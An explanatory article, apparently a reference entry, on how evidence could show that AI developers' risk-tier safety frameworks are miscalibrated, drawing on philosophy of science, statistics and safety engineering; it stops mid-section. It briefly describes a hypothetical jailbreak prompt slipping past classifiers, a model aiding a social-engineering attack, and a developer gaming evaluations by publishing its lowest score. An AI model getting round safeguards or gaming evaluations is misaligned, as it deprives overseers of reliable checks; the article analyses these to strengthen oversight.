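# Falsifiability of AI safety frameworks: what evidence would show that a risk-tier scheme is miscalibrated

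## What risk tiers are and what they claim

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do at each level of risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. OpenAI followed that December and Google in May 2024. These policies began as voluntary promises, and some now also serve as compliance documents for laws in California and the European Union.

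Most frameworks sort models into levels called risk tiers, usually by what the models can do, and the developer attaches particular safeguards to each tier. A capability threshold is the described ability at which a model passes from one tier to the next. A safeguard is any measure meant to lower the risk from a model, such as refusals, classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs), access limits, monitoring or security.

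Developers want to know how much harm a model will do, but nobody can measure that before release. Risk tiers sort models by ability instead, because ability is easier to test in advance. The scheme therefore depends on guesses about how ability relates to harm, and if those guesses are wrong, the boundaries between tiers are in the wrong place.

### From threshold to safeguard: OpenAI's cyber tiers

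OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, defines severe harm to include any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. It names four categories in which such harm might arise: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It sets three tiers for cyberattack.

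| Tier | What the model can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps no more than public resources do, or gives real technical help to attacks that use known methods | Explaining a published exploit; advice that keeps a campaign running longer |
| 2 | Gives small organisations substantial uplift by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of practical vulnerabilities | Scaling up existing kinds of attack; long, stealthy campaigns |
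| 3 | With tools but no human help, finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working exploits for them, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a single high-level goal | Campaigns that the model directs itself and adapts as defenders respond |

Uplift here means how much more successful a person is at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Tier 1 already covers technical help with live attacks. The capability threshold between Tier 1 and Tier 2 lies roughly where the model moves from advising an attacker to removing the bottlenecks that keep small groups from attacking at scale.

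OpenAI runs automated tests before release to help determine whether a model has reached a threshold. The tests measure proxies for dangerous abilities. For example, breaking into a practice network is some evidence that a model could break into a real one, such as a bank's. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Low scores can help rule out a higher tier. Because high scores don't prove that a model belongs in one, OpenAI also gathers evidence that takes longer to collect, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, and then makes what it calls a holistic judgment.

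Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's older and still separate policy, describes this step more fully. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, on its highest settings, with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

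That uncertainty has led OpenAI to what can be called precautionary classification, which means treating a model as higher-tier because tests cannot rule that tier out, not because they show the model has reached it. In August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out the top cyber level for an upcoming model named Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stressed that this was a preliminary assessment, not a classification, but it paused the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at that level in *Path to Astra*.

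The last step is the safeguard. In the governance framework, OpenAI promises to tailor safeguards to the model and how it is released, rather than fix a list for each tier, and not to deploy if the remaining risk is too high. The Preparedness Framework sets more definite requirements at two levels, High and Critical. Their cyber definitions nearly repeat the wording of Tiers 2 and 3, although OpenAI does not state that they match. An accompanying post, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), explained that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and that Critical capability could open new ones. At High, OpenAI requires set standards of security, protection against misuse before any outside release, and protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At Critical, it commits to halting further development until it has specified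 adequate safeguards. These rules may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*.

### How other schemes draw their lines

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, has no numbered ladder for future models. Anthropic lists four thresholds instead:

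- significant help to people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to stand in for the scarce experts needed to make novel ones
- AI systems that have enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences
- automation, or dramatic acceleration, of the work of top research teams

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take itself and those it thinks the whole industry should take. It does not promise to meet the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Earlier versions of the framework tied lists of controls to "AI Safety Levels". Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and prefers to ask what argument a developer should have to make. It also concedes that it cannot yet give much detail on which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

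Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines two kinds of capability level. Without safeguards, a model at a critical capability level could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Tracked capability levels, which Google added in April 2026, are lower and concern harm that is significant but not severe. Alert thresholds are set slightly below the critical levels so that a model does not pass a critical level unnoticed between two rounds of testing. A model reaches the critical level for cyber if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to produce additional expected harm at severe scale. Placing a model at this level therefore requires an estimate of harm, whereas OpenAI's cyber tiers describe what a model can do and leave readers to infer the harm.

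The European Union's 2024 AI Act assigns AI systems to risk tiers mostly by how they are used. It bans a few practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. For chatbots and some synthetic media it mainly requires disclosure, and it leaves most other uses alone. The same model can therefore fall in several tiers, depending on who is using it and for what, so no test of its abilities could reveal its tier. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to satisfy them.

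| Scheme | What it sorts | Levels | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, governance framework | Model capabilities | Three tiers each for cyber and loss of control, and for weapons (mainly chemical and biological); none yet for manipulation | Safeguards to suit the model and its release; no release if the remaining risk is too high |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Model capabilities | High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement | Set standards at High; a halt to development at Critical until standards exist |
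| Anthropic | Model capabilities, and in one case how people rely on the model | Four separate thresholds | Company plans, plus stricter recommendations for the industry |
| Google | Model capabilities | Tracked and critical levels | An assessment of the remaining risk; at critical levels also a recommended level of security and a written safety argument |
| EU AI Act | Mostly uses | Banned, high-risk, disclosure duties, everything else | Prohibition, heavy duties, notice to users, or no new duties |

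### Five claims inside a tier scheme

"This framework is well calibrated" is too vague to test. It helps to break it into smaller claims about the world, and five seem to be enough: placement, threshold, safeguard, ordering and coverage. This division is the reference's own, and none of the developers above lays out its framework this way. All five claims depend on someone first choosing how much harm is acceptable, and evidence about models cannot show that choice to be false.

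The *placement claim* is that a given model is in a given tier. Suppose OpenAI put a model in Tier 1, and a month after release an outside team connected it to better tools and watched it carry out a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended practice network. That would count against the placement, whether or not the tiers themselves are sound. The claim is weaker when a developer puts a model in Tier 3 as a precaution, because it cannot rule out Tier 3 abilities. The developer has not asserted that the model has those abilities, so later finding that it lacks them would not make the original claim false.

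Anthropic faces a dispute over which risk tier its models belong in. Its threshold for automated research can be met if AI progress is twice as fast as before and much of the doubling plausibly comes from AI doing the research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of Anthropic's internal work. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been growing since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI.

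In a comment quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the threshold as already crossed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is close to two and its interval reaches well to either side, so the measurement does not settle whether the threshold has been crossed. The wording does not settle it either, because Anthropic also requires that the trend, if it continued, would seem likely to bring still greater acceleration, and people can disagree about that even with the same numbers.

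The *threshold claim* is that risk below a tier's line is acceptable without the next tier's safeguards. Google commits itself to almost exactly this. It will deem a model that reaches none of its levels acceptable to develop and deploy, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the harm. Suppose a gang with little skill used a model that truly belonged in Tier 1 to shut down a payments company, causing $5 billion in losses, and investigators established that the gang would have failed without the model. The threshold would then be too high, even though the model was classified correctly.

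Whether the $5 billion attack would count against OpenAI's threshold claim depends on which of its documents is applied. The governance framework counts an incident as severe if losses exceed $1 billion. The Preparedness Framework reserves the term for losses of hundreds of billions of dollars, or death or grave injury to thousands of people. The cyber thresholds are worded almost identically in both, but the attack would count against the claim only under the governance framework. A threshold claim has no definite content until the harm it is supposed to prevent is quantified. Google's cyber level has a different problem. Its definition includes expected harm at severe scale, so Google could respond to almost any severe attack by conceding that it had assigned the model too low a level, without ever conceding that the threshold itself was wrong.

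Above the line, the scheme relies on the *safeguard claim* that the attached measures bring risk down to the accepted level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes this checkable, at least on paper, because the company commits to choosing a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a level it must reach. For example, a Tier 2 model might be protected by classifiers and account monitoring. If someone posts a prompt on a forum that gets past the classifiers, and several groups use it for two months to break into company networks without the monitoring catching any of them, the safeguard claim was false, even though the tier and the decision to add protection were right.

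The *ordering claim*, that higher tiers carry more risk than lower ones, could be false. Developers seldom defend it, perhaps because it sounds true by definition. It would be in doubt if matched teams of amateurs broke into more test networks with a Tier 1 model than with a Tier 2 model, both with the safeguards off. That could happen if OpenAI's tests rewarded advanced technical skill while amateurs mostly needed patient, clear instructions. The safeguards have to be off because a low success rate with the Tier 2 model might otherwise show only that its safeguards work.

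The *coverage claim* is that no severe harm comes from categories or activities outside the tiers. An influence campaign that set off a run on a sound bank and destroyed $2 billion would count against a scheme with no tier for persuasion. Developers already disagree about which risks need tiers. Google has a critical level for harmful manipulation, though it calls it exploratory. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria for inclusion, and in the governance framework it names manipulation as a risk without setting tiers for it. Anthropic has no threshold for manipulation, and none specifically for cyberattack, for which OpenAI has a full ladder. These differences do not show who is wrong, since a developer may handle a risk under some other policy. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it relies on an assumption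 of this kind. One of the numbered claims in its argument about misaligned models is that its "threat modeling", the work of listing the ways in which harm could come about, is sufficient.

### Two directions of error

A risk-tier scheme is miscalibrated when its levels do not match the harm that occurs or would occur. It can be too lax or too strict.

When a risk-tier scheme is too lax, it allows harm that the developer had committed to preventing. A model may be placed in too low a tier, the threshold for a tier may be too high, the safeguards may be too weak, or the danger may lie in a category nobody thought to include. The harm falls largely on people who had no part in the decision, such as the patients of a hospital whose systems go down.

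When a risk-tier scheme is too strict, the developer blocks useful work. This matters especially in cybersecurity, where a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the person trying to fix it, and a refusal stops both. For its cyber level, Google recommends moderately strong protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It argues that stronger protection would probably hold back innovation too much to be worthwhile, partly because automated defence could reduce the damage from a stolen model. The Free Press Journal reported that a significant number of Astra and cyber research projects at OpenAI were still on hold in mid-August 2026. If Astra had turned out to be well short of the top level, caution would have delayed that work unnecessarily.

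Strictness also misdirects effort, and Anthropic has recorded two cases in its policy's change log. The first version, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate and adapt on their own. By October 2024, Anthropic had concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for stronger safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. In the same revision, it relaxed a rule requiring a full assessment every three months, because the rule had led staff to run frequent tests when they could have been building better ones.

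A scheme can also be too strict and too lax at once, with heavy protection around an ability that hardly matters and little around one that does. Anthropic said it gave up prespecified tests in 2024 because of a similar worry, that they might miss emerging risks or be overly conservative compared with the threshold people actually cared about.

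## What it takes to show that a tier scheme is wrong

One objection is that a safety framework is a policy, and policies are neither true nor false. "Tier 2 models must have account monitoring" is an instruction, like "trucks over 20 tonnes may not use this bridge". People can break an instruction, and it can be foolish, but no observation could contradict it.

Whoever sets a bridge's weight limit at 20 tonnes believes that the bridge will hold anything lighter. If it collapses under a 15-tonne truck, that belief was false. Likewise, a developer that requires monitoring in Tier 2 but not in Tier 1 must believe something about what the models in each tier can do and how much harm would follow. Those beliefs are the placement, threshold, safeguard, ordering and coverage claims. If evidence refuted them, the policy would still be a coherent set of instructions, but the developer would have lost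 its reason for following them.

According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), existing frameworks contain implicit arguments that developers could turn into safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, treats the first version of Anthropic's policy as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the company infers a risk level from test results and other indicators. The instrument lacks validity if the levels do not track the risk, and it lacks reliability if different evaluators would put the same model at different levels.

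*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists the kinds of safety claim that developers publish. Two of these, that a model has or has not crossed a threshold and that safeguards are adequate, are close to the placement and safeguard claims. The list does not include claims about ordering.

### What a tier rules out

The best-known account of how evidence can count against a theory comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science*, a lecture on his own work, Popper (1957) compared two theories. When he told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that no human behaviour could conflict with Adler's theory. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun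 would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If the photographs taken in 1919 had shown no shift, they would have refuted Einstein's theory.

Popper concluded that a good theory forbids certain things from happening, and the more it forbids, the better. Agreement with the evidence counts in a theory's favor only when the theory made a prediction that could have turned out false.

The claim "Tier 1 models pose low risk" is almost impossible to refute. If nobody is harmed, the developer can say the risk was low, and if somebody is, it can say low risk never meant no risk. The claim "In the two years after release, nobody without professional training will use a Tier 1 model to cause $1 billion of damage" is much better by Popper's standard, because everyone can tell what would contradict it.

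Claims that a model belongs in a low tier are also easier to refute than claims that it belongs in a high one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that one black swan refutes "all swans are white", but failing to find a unicorn in one place does not refute "unicorns exist". Similarly, a developer who puts a model in Tier 1 claims that no way of using it will produce a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target, so a single demonstration refutes the placement. A developer who puts it in Tier 2 claims that some way exists, and testers who fail to find one may not have looked hard enough. A developer who classifies the model as a precaution claims even less. The developer can make the Tier 2 claim refutable by narrowing it, for example to "five experts with standard tools will manage a complete attack within a month".

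Developers face the same imbalance when they try to show that something is safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) presents a mathematical safety argument for AI systems that make predictions, and part of the argument assumes that a certain quantity is small. Finding many dangerous predictors in a specified range would falsify that assumption, but probes that find none are not enough to certify it.

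### Which claim an incident refutes

Even a definite prediction can fail without revealing what was wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a theory usually yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, called auxiliary hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* sets the problem out as a short argument:

1. If the theory and the auxiliary hypotheses are all true, we will observe O.
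2. We do not observe O.
3. So the theory and the auxiliary hypotheses are not all true.

Logic leaves open which of them to give up.

In a hypothetical case, a developer uses OpenAI's three cyber tiers and releases a Tier 2 model with classifiers and account monitoring. Four people with no professional training use it to attack a payroll company. The model writes a phone script that persuades a help-desk worker to reset a manager's password. It then finds a way through the company's network and destroys the backups. Losses reach $1.5 billion, and investigators agree that the group would have failed without the model.

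The developer had predicted that nothing like this would happen. Any of its five claims could therefore be wrong, although the prediction depended little on the ordering claim, and testing that claim would require separate evidence.

| Claim | Finding that would put the blame here | How the developer could deflect it |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | Given the group's tools, the model plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a single instruction, which is a Tier 3 ability | The tools did the work, and a weaker model would have done as well with them |
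| Threshold | The model has only Tier 2 abilities, and they were enough | Testers elicited too little, and the model belonged in Tier 3 all along |
| Safeguard | The classifiers and monitoring ran as designed and missed the attack | A reseller had switched the monitoring off |
| Ordering | With safeguards off, matched teams of amateurs repeat the attack more successfully with this model than with a Tier 3 model | The teams had more practice with this model |
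| Coverage | The phone script was the decisive step, and the scheme has no tier for persuasion | Any confidence trickster could have written the script, and the decisive step was in the network |

Each excuse could be true, and investigators can check most of them. For example, they can give a weaker model the same tools, or read the logs to see whether the monitoring was on. A developer that excuses one claim also often admits that another was wrong. If it defends the threshold by saying that its testers elicited too little of the model's capability, it admits that the model was in the wrong tier.

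The excuse that an incident was a freak event deserves particular scrutiny because it leaves all five claims intact. It is sometimes right, since any scheme that accepts some risk must expect an occasional disaster. But unless the developer has stated beforehand how many such events it expects, it can use this excuse after every incident.

People can also dispute the observation. The payroll company's insurers might put the loss at $1.5 billion while the developer's accountants put it at $900 million, which is below the $1 billion threshold in OpenAI's governance framework. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Popper saw that any check on a disputed observation can also be disputed. At some point people have to agree to accept a result, and they will find that easier before they know who it will make look bad.

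### Telling an honest revision from a rescue

Popper thought that scientists could keep a theory after a failed prediction if the change that saved it made a new prediction that could also fail. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws implied, astronomers kept the laws and guessed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where that planet must be and found Neptune there in 1846. Popper objected to ad hoc rescues, which explain the failure away and predict nothing new.

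Imre Lakatos built this distinction into a test for sequences of theories. In his account, scientists protect a hard core of central ideas by adjusting the auxiliary hypotheses around it. The sequence is progressive if each new version predicts something surprising and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions fail.

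The attack on the payroll company shows how this test applies. If the developer blames poor elicitation, it should predict that the model will score at Tier 3 when testers use the group's tools, and that other models it tested in the old way will also score higher. If they do, the developer has evidence that its old tests underestimated the models' capabilities. If it says only that the attackers were unusually persistent, and predicts nothing about other models, it has merely protected its scheme from the evidence against it.

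Google's cyber threshold is especially easy to defend against counterevidence, because Google can respond to each severe attack by reclassifying the model involved as critical. This would count as progress only if Google used what it learned from one attack to identify other critical-level models before anyone did harm with them.

Lakatos's test applies to relaxations too. When Anthropic decided in 2024 that a certain ability of models to replicate on their own did not call for stronger safeguards, it made a new prediction, at least implicitly, that models with that ability would not cause catastrophes that the stronger safeguards would have prevented. Anthropic could have written that prediction down.

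Lakatos was more patient with failed predictions than a safety regulator should be. He defended the astronomers who kept Newton's theory for decades although it did not fit Mercury's orbit. Their delay endangered nobody, but a developer that keeps a suspect threshold while it looks for an explanation puts other people at risk. The developer can instead apply the next tier's safeguards while it investigates whether the threshold is right.

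### When passing a test counts

A claim may also survive because nobody tested it hard. As the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues in *Severe Testing* (2025), data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. She calls this property severity.

One safeguard claim is that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts get past a model's classifiers. Suppose a red team, people the developer asks to attack its system, makes 50 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 5%, the chance of 50 failures would be 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the test would have had a 92% chance of exposing the weakness. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 50 failures would be 0.99^50, or about 61%. This result is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 5% but poor evidence that it is below 1%. To have a 95% chance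 of catching a 1% rate, the team would need about 300 attempts, and even then the result would apply only to attackers no better than the red team.

Severity also depends on how people choose which results to report. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of scoring below the danger line on one run of a test. If the developer runs the test five times and publishes the lowest score, the model's chance of passing rises to 67%. The published score would look the same as one from a single run.

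Statisticians disagree about how much this should matter. Many Bayesians measure evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two rival hypotheses. The defenders of Bayes factors whom Mayo answers accept that the severity of the test doesn't change this number. Mayo replies that anyone who can choose a hypothesis after seeing the data can find one that fits well. A Bayesian who knew about all five runs could allow for them, but outsiders may see only the published score, and the developer that chose that score also wants to release the model. This is a strong reason to name the claim and the test in advance, whichever side is right about statistics in general.

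Mayo also warns against testing a claim only against a feeble rival. One white swan refutes "all swans are black" and is compatible with "90% of swans are white", but it is little evidence that the figure is 90% rather than 30%. A year without a severe incident is weak evidence for a threshold for the same reason. It refutes the claim that models just below the threshold cause a severe incident every month, but few people believed that, and it may fit a threshold that is somewhat too high almost as well as one that is right.

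### Scoring tiers as forecasts

Forecasters use "calibrated" in a precise sense. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 20% of the days for which she gives a 20% chance of rain, about 70% of the days for which she gives 70%, and so on.

One common measure of forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each event, take the probability *p* that the forecaster gave and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all *N* events:

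Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

A hypothetical developer has ten models, five in a high tier and five in a low one. Three forecasters estimate, for each model, the chance that outside testers will get it to complete an attack on a practice network within six months. The testers succeed with four of the high-tier models and one of the low-tier models.

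| Forecaster | High-tier models | Low-tier models | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Carla | 99% | 1% | 0.20 |

Ana is off by 0.2 on eight of the models and by 0.8 on the other two, so her squared errors add up to 1.6, an average of 0.16 per model. Ben is perfectly calibrated, because half of the ten attacks succeeded, but his forecasts don't distinguish between the models. Carla separates the models exactly as Ana does but loses points for overconfidence.

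If the forecasters had said only "high" and "low", nobody could have told Ana's forecasts from Carla's. A fourth forecaster who meant 10% by "high" and 1% by "low" would have used the same words, but his probabilities would have scored 0.42. A tier scheme without probabilities therefore has no Brier score, and a developer that supplied the numbers afterwards could pick the ones that best fitted the outcomes.

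In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five developers' frameworks from 2023 to 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that is very pessimistic about advanced AI. They found that none provided for assigning probabilities to anything. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since revised their frameworks but still define the thresholds described above in words. Collman and colleagues expect developers to object that critics would attack any numbers they published, and reply that inviting such criticism is much of the reason to publish them. A number that outsiders can criticise is more useful than an unstated belief that the risk is low enough.

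Outsiders can test the order of the tiers even without probabilities. In the example, each high-tier model can be paired with each low-tier one, which gives 25 pairs. The testers succeeded only with the high-tier model in 16 pairs and only with the low-tier model in one, and the other eight were ties. This supports the ordering claim, but the order could be just as good if every model were far more dangerous than the developer believed. A scheme can therefore pass this test with every threshold in the wrong place.

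A stated upper bound is more informative. If the developer says that testers will succeed with at most 10% of low-tier models, one success among five models tested does not refute the bound, because at a rate of 10% at least one success would happen about 41% of the time. Three or more successes would happen less than 1% of the time, so if testers succeed with three, the developer should give up the bound.

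Upper bounds can show only that a scheme is too lax. A prediction of "at most 10%" would still be true if the true rate were one in a million and the low tier's safeguards were a waste of money. To find out whether its scheme is too strict, a developer also needs a lower bound, such as "testers will succeed with at least half of our high-tier models".

### Indicators that can falsify a safety case

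The closest engineering precedent comes from self-driving vehicles. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires the manufacturer to provide a safety case and to use safety performance indicators to monitor whether its claims remain true. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) explains that each indicator consists of a measurement and a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measurement falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false.

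For example, a camera that misses 1% of pedestrians might be good enough or terrible, depending on the car's other sensors. The figure becomes a safety performance indicator only when the manufacturer sets a limit on misses and says which safety claim fails if the camera exceeds it. Smooth cornering, which may matter to passengers, is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it. In a slide presentation on vehicle safety, Koopman (2021) also suggested counting how often a car enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian and how often engineers find defects in the design process.

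A developer could treat its safeguard claim the same way. Its red team could open accounts that behave like those of known criminals, and the developer could commit to its monitoring catching 90% of them within a week. If the monitoring caught only 60% of a large number of these accounts, the developer would know the claim was false without waiting for a real criminal to do damage.

UL 4600 distinguishes such leading indicators, which give warning before a serious loss, from lagging ones, such as collision counts. Under the standard, a safety case cannot rely on lagging indicators alone. UL 4600 also strongly recommends what amounts to a calibration check, which is to compare the losses predicted from leading indicators with the losses that followed and adjust the indicators accordingly.

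A single crash does not necessarily falsify a safety claim. Koopman and Kane describe a manufacturer that allows for one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. When one happens, the manufacturer has to check the whole fleet's record to see whether it was the incident it had allowed for or part of a trend. Similarly, the developer could call the payroll attack a freak event only if it had allowed for one.

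Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that these indicators can look fine even when the claim they track is false, and that a warning may come too late to prevent a loss. They propose a second layer of indicators to monitor the first, including one that would trigger whenever a serious loss occurred without any earlier warning from the first layer. In a tier scheme, this indicator would trigger if a severe incident involved a model whose test scores and safeguard checks had all looked good. It would show that the developer had been monitoring the wrong things, but it would not identify the false claim, so Duhem's problem would remain.

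The standard also doesn't settle how safe is safe enough. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that UL 4600 lets whoever writes the safety case define "safe". A manufacturer could meet all its thresholds because it had set lenient ones, and an AI developer could do the same with a lenient definition of severe harm.

### Defeaters

Safety engineers also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. Suppose a developer puts a model in Tier 1 because it failed to break into a practice bank network.

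- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim false. For example, an outside team got the model to carry out a complete attack on a similar network.
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, a bug stopped the model from using its tools during the test.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a flaw in the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. For example, the practice bank was much better defended than the Tier 2 definition requires, so a Tier 2 model might have failed there too.

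Of these examples, only the outside team's success is evidence that the model is in the wrong tier. The model may still belong in Tier 1 despite the bug and the unusually strong defences, but the developer no longer has good grounds for saying so.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a method in which a claim counts as unsupported until someone refutes the defeater affecting it or accepts that defeater as a residual doubt. Every claim that rests on it also counts as unsupported. The bug would therefore leave the model's Tier 1 placement unsupported, along with any conclusion that it was safe to release. The developer would have to respond even if no incident had occurred and critics had not shown that one was likely.

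That gives developers a reason to dismiss defeaters too quickly, or to fill a safety case with weak ones. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, presumably objections so easy to answer that they make the argument look better tested than it is. By Mayo's standard, answering a hundred of them would add almost no support for the argument, because developers could have answered them even if its conclusion were false.

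*Defeater Cards* proposes recording why someone raised or dismissed each defeater, how serious it could be and what the judgment assumes. For example, a developer might dismiss the worry about the over-defended practice bank by assuming that small gangs lack the patience for long attacks, even on weaker targets. If the developer records that assumption, reviewers could reopen the question once a model can carry out long attacks for the gangs.

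## Evidence from controlled experiments and capability tests

Most developers use nearly the same main threshold for biological weapons. According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, six large companies all ask whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. Researchers usually answer causal questions like this with a randomised trial.

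### How an uplift trial tests a tier

Researchers recruit a group of people and randomly choose who gets the model. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally skilled and patient, so if one does much better, the model is the likely reason. If 30% of the people with the model complete a task and 10% of those without it do, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or threefold.

A trial like this almost directly tests a developer's claim about which risk tier a model belongs in. If the developer had placed the model below the threshold for significantly helping novices, it would have to explain why a threefold improvement was not significant help.

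A trial tests a threshold claim less directly, because the claim is about harm, which a trial does not measure. The test works best when a developer sets its threshold as a test score. Imagine a developer that adds safeguards only to models scoring above 60% on a biology exam. If a trial showed that a model scoring 55% helped novices a great deal, the threshold would be too high, and if a model scoring 80% gave them no help, it might be too low. In a METR post (2026), one of the people who ran the trial described below proposes using trials this way, to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. Someone still has to judge how uplift in a laboratory translates into harm, and the two need not rise together. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a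 repeat trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Researchers usually switch off the safeguards for these trials, because otherwise a poor result might only mean that the model refused to help. The trials therefore don't test the safeguard claim, but adding a third group that used the ordinary public version of the model would test it too.

### A trial with 153 novices

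*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, which ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

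The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous. They registered their main outcome before the trial began, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.759).

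The other results weakly suggest that the models helped. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The gap was widest on one of the core tasks, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (*P* = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but the researchers did not correct for having made several comparisons.

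Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because each step requires completing the ones before it, so a few extra people who got far could put their group ahead on many steps at once. Using a statistical model that accounts for the sequence, the researchers estimated the probability that AI had helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

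Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers also pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that, given the data and their assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies in that range. This is probably the best single summary of the trial, but the researchers chose the analysis after the completion rates had disappointed them, so by Mayo's standard it was a less severe test than the one they had registered.

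### How large an effect the trial could have found

A null result is informative only if the trial would probably have detected a real effect. The probability of detecting one is the trial's power, which depends on the number of participants, the size of the effect and how often people succeed without help.

From pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish the core tasks. They planned for a 90% chance of a significant result, which at those rates required about 75 people per group. The tasks proved far harder than they expected.

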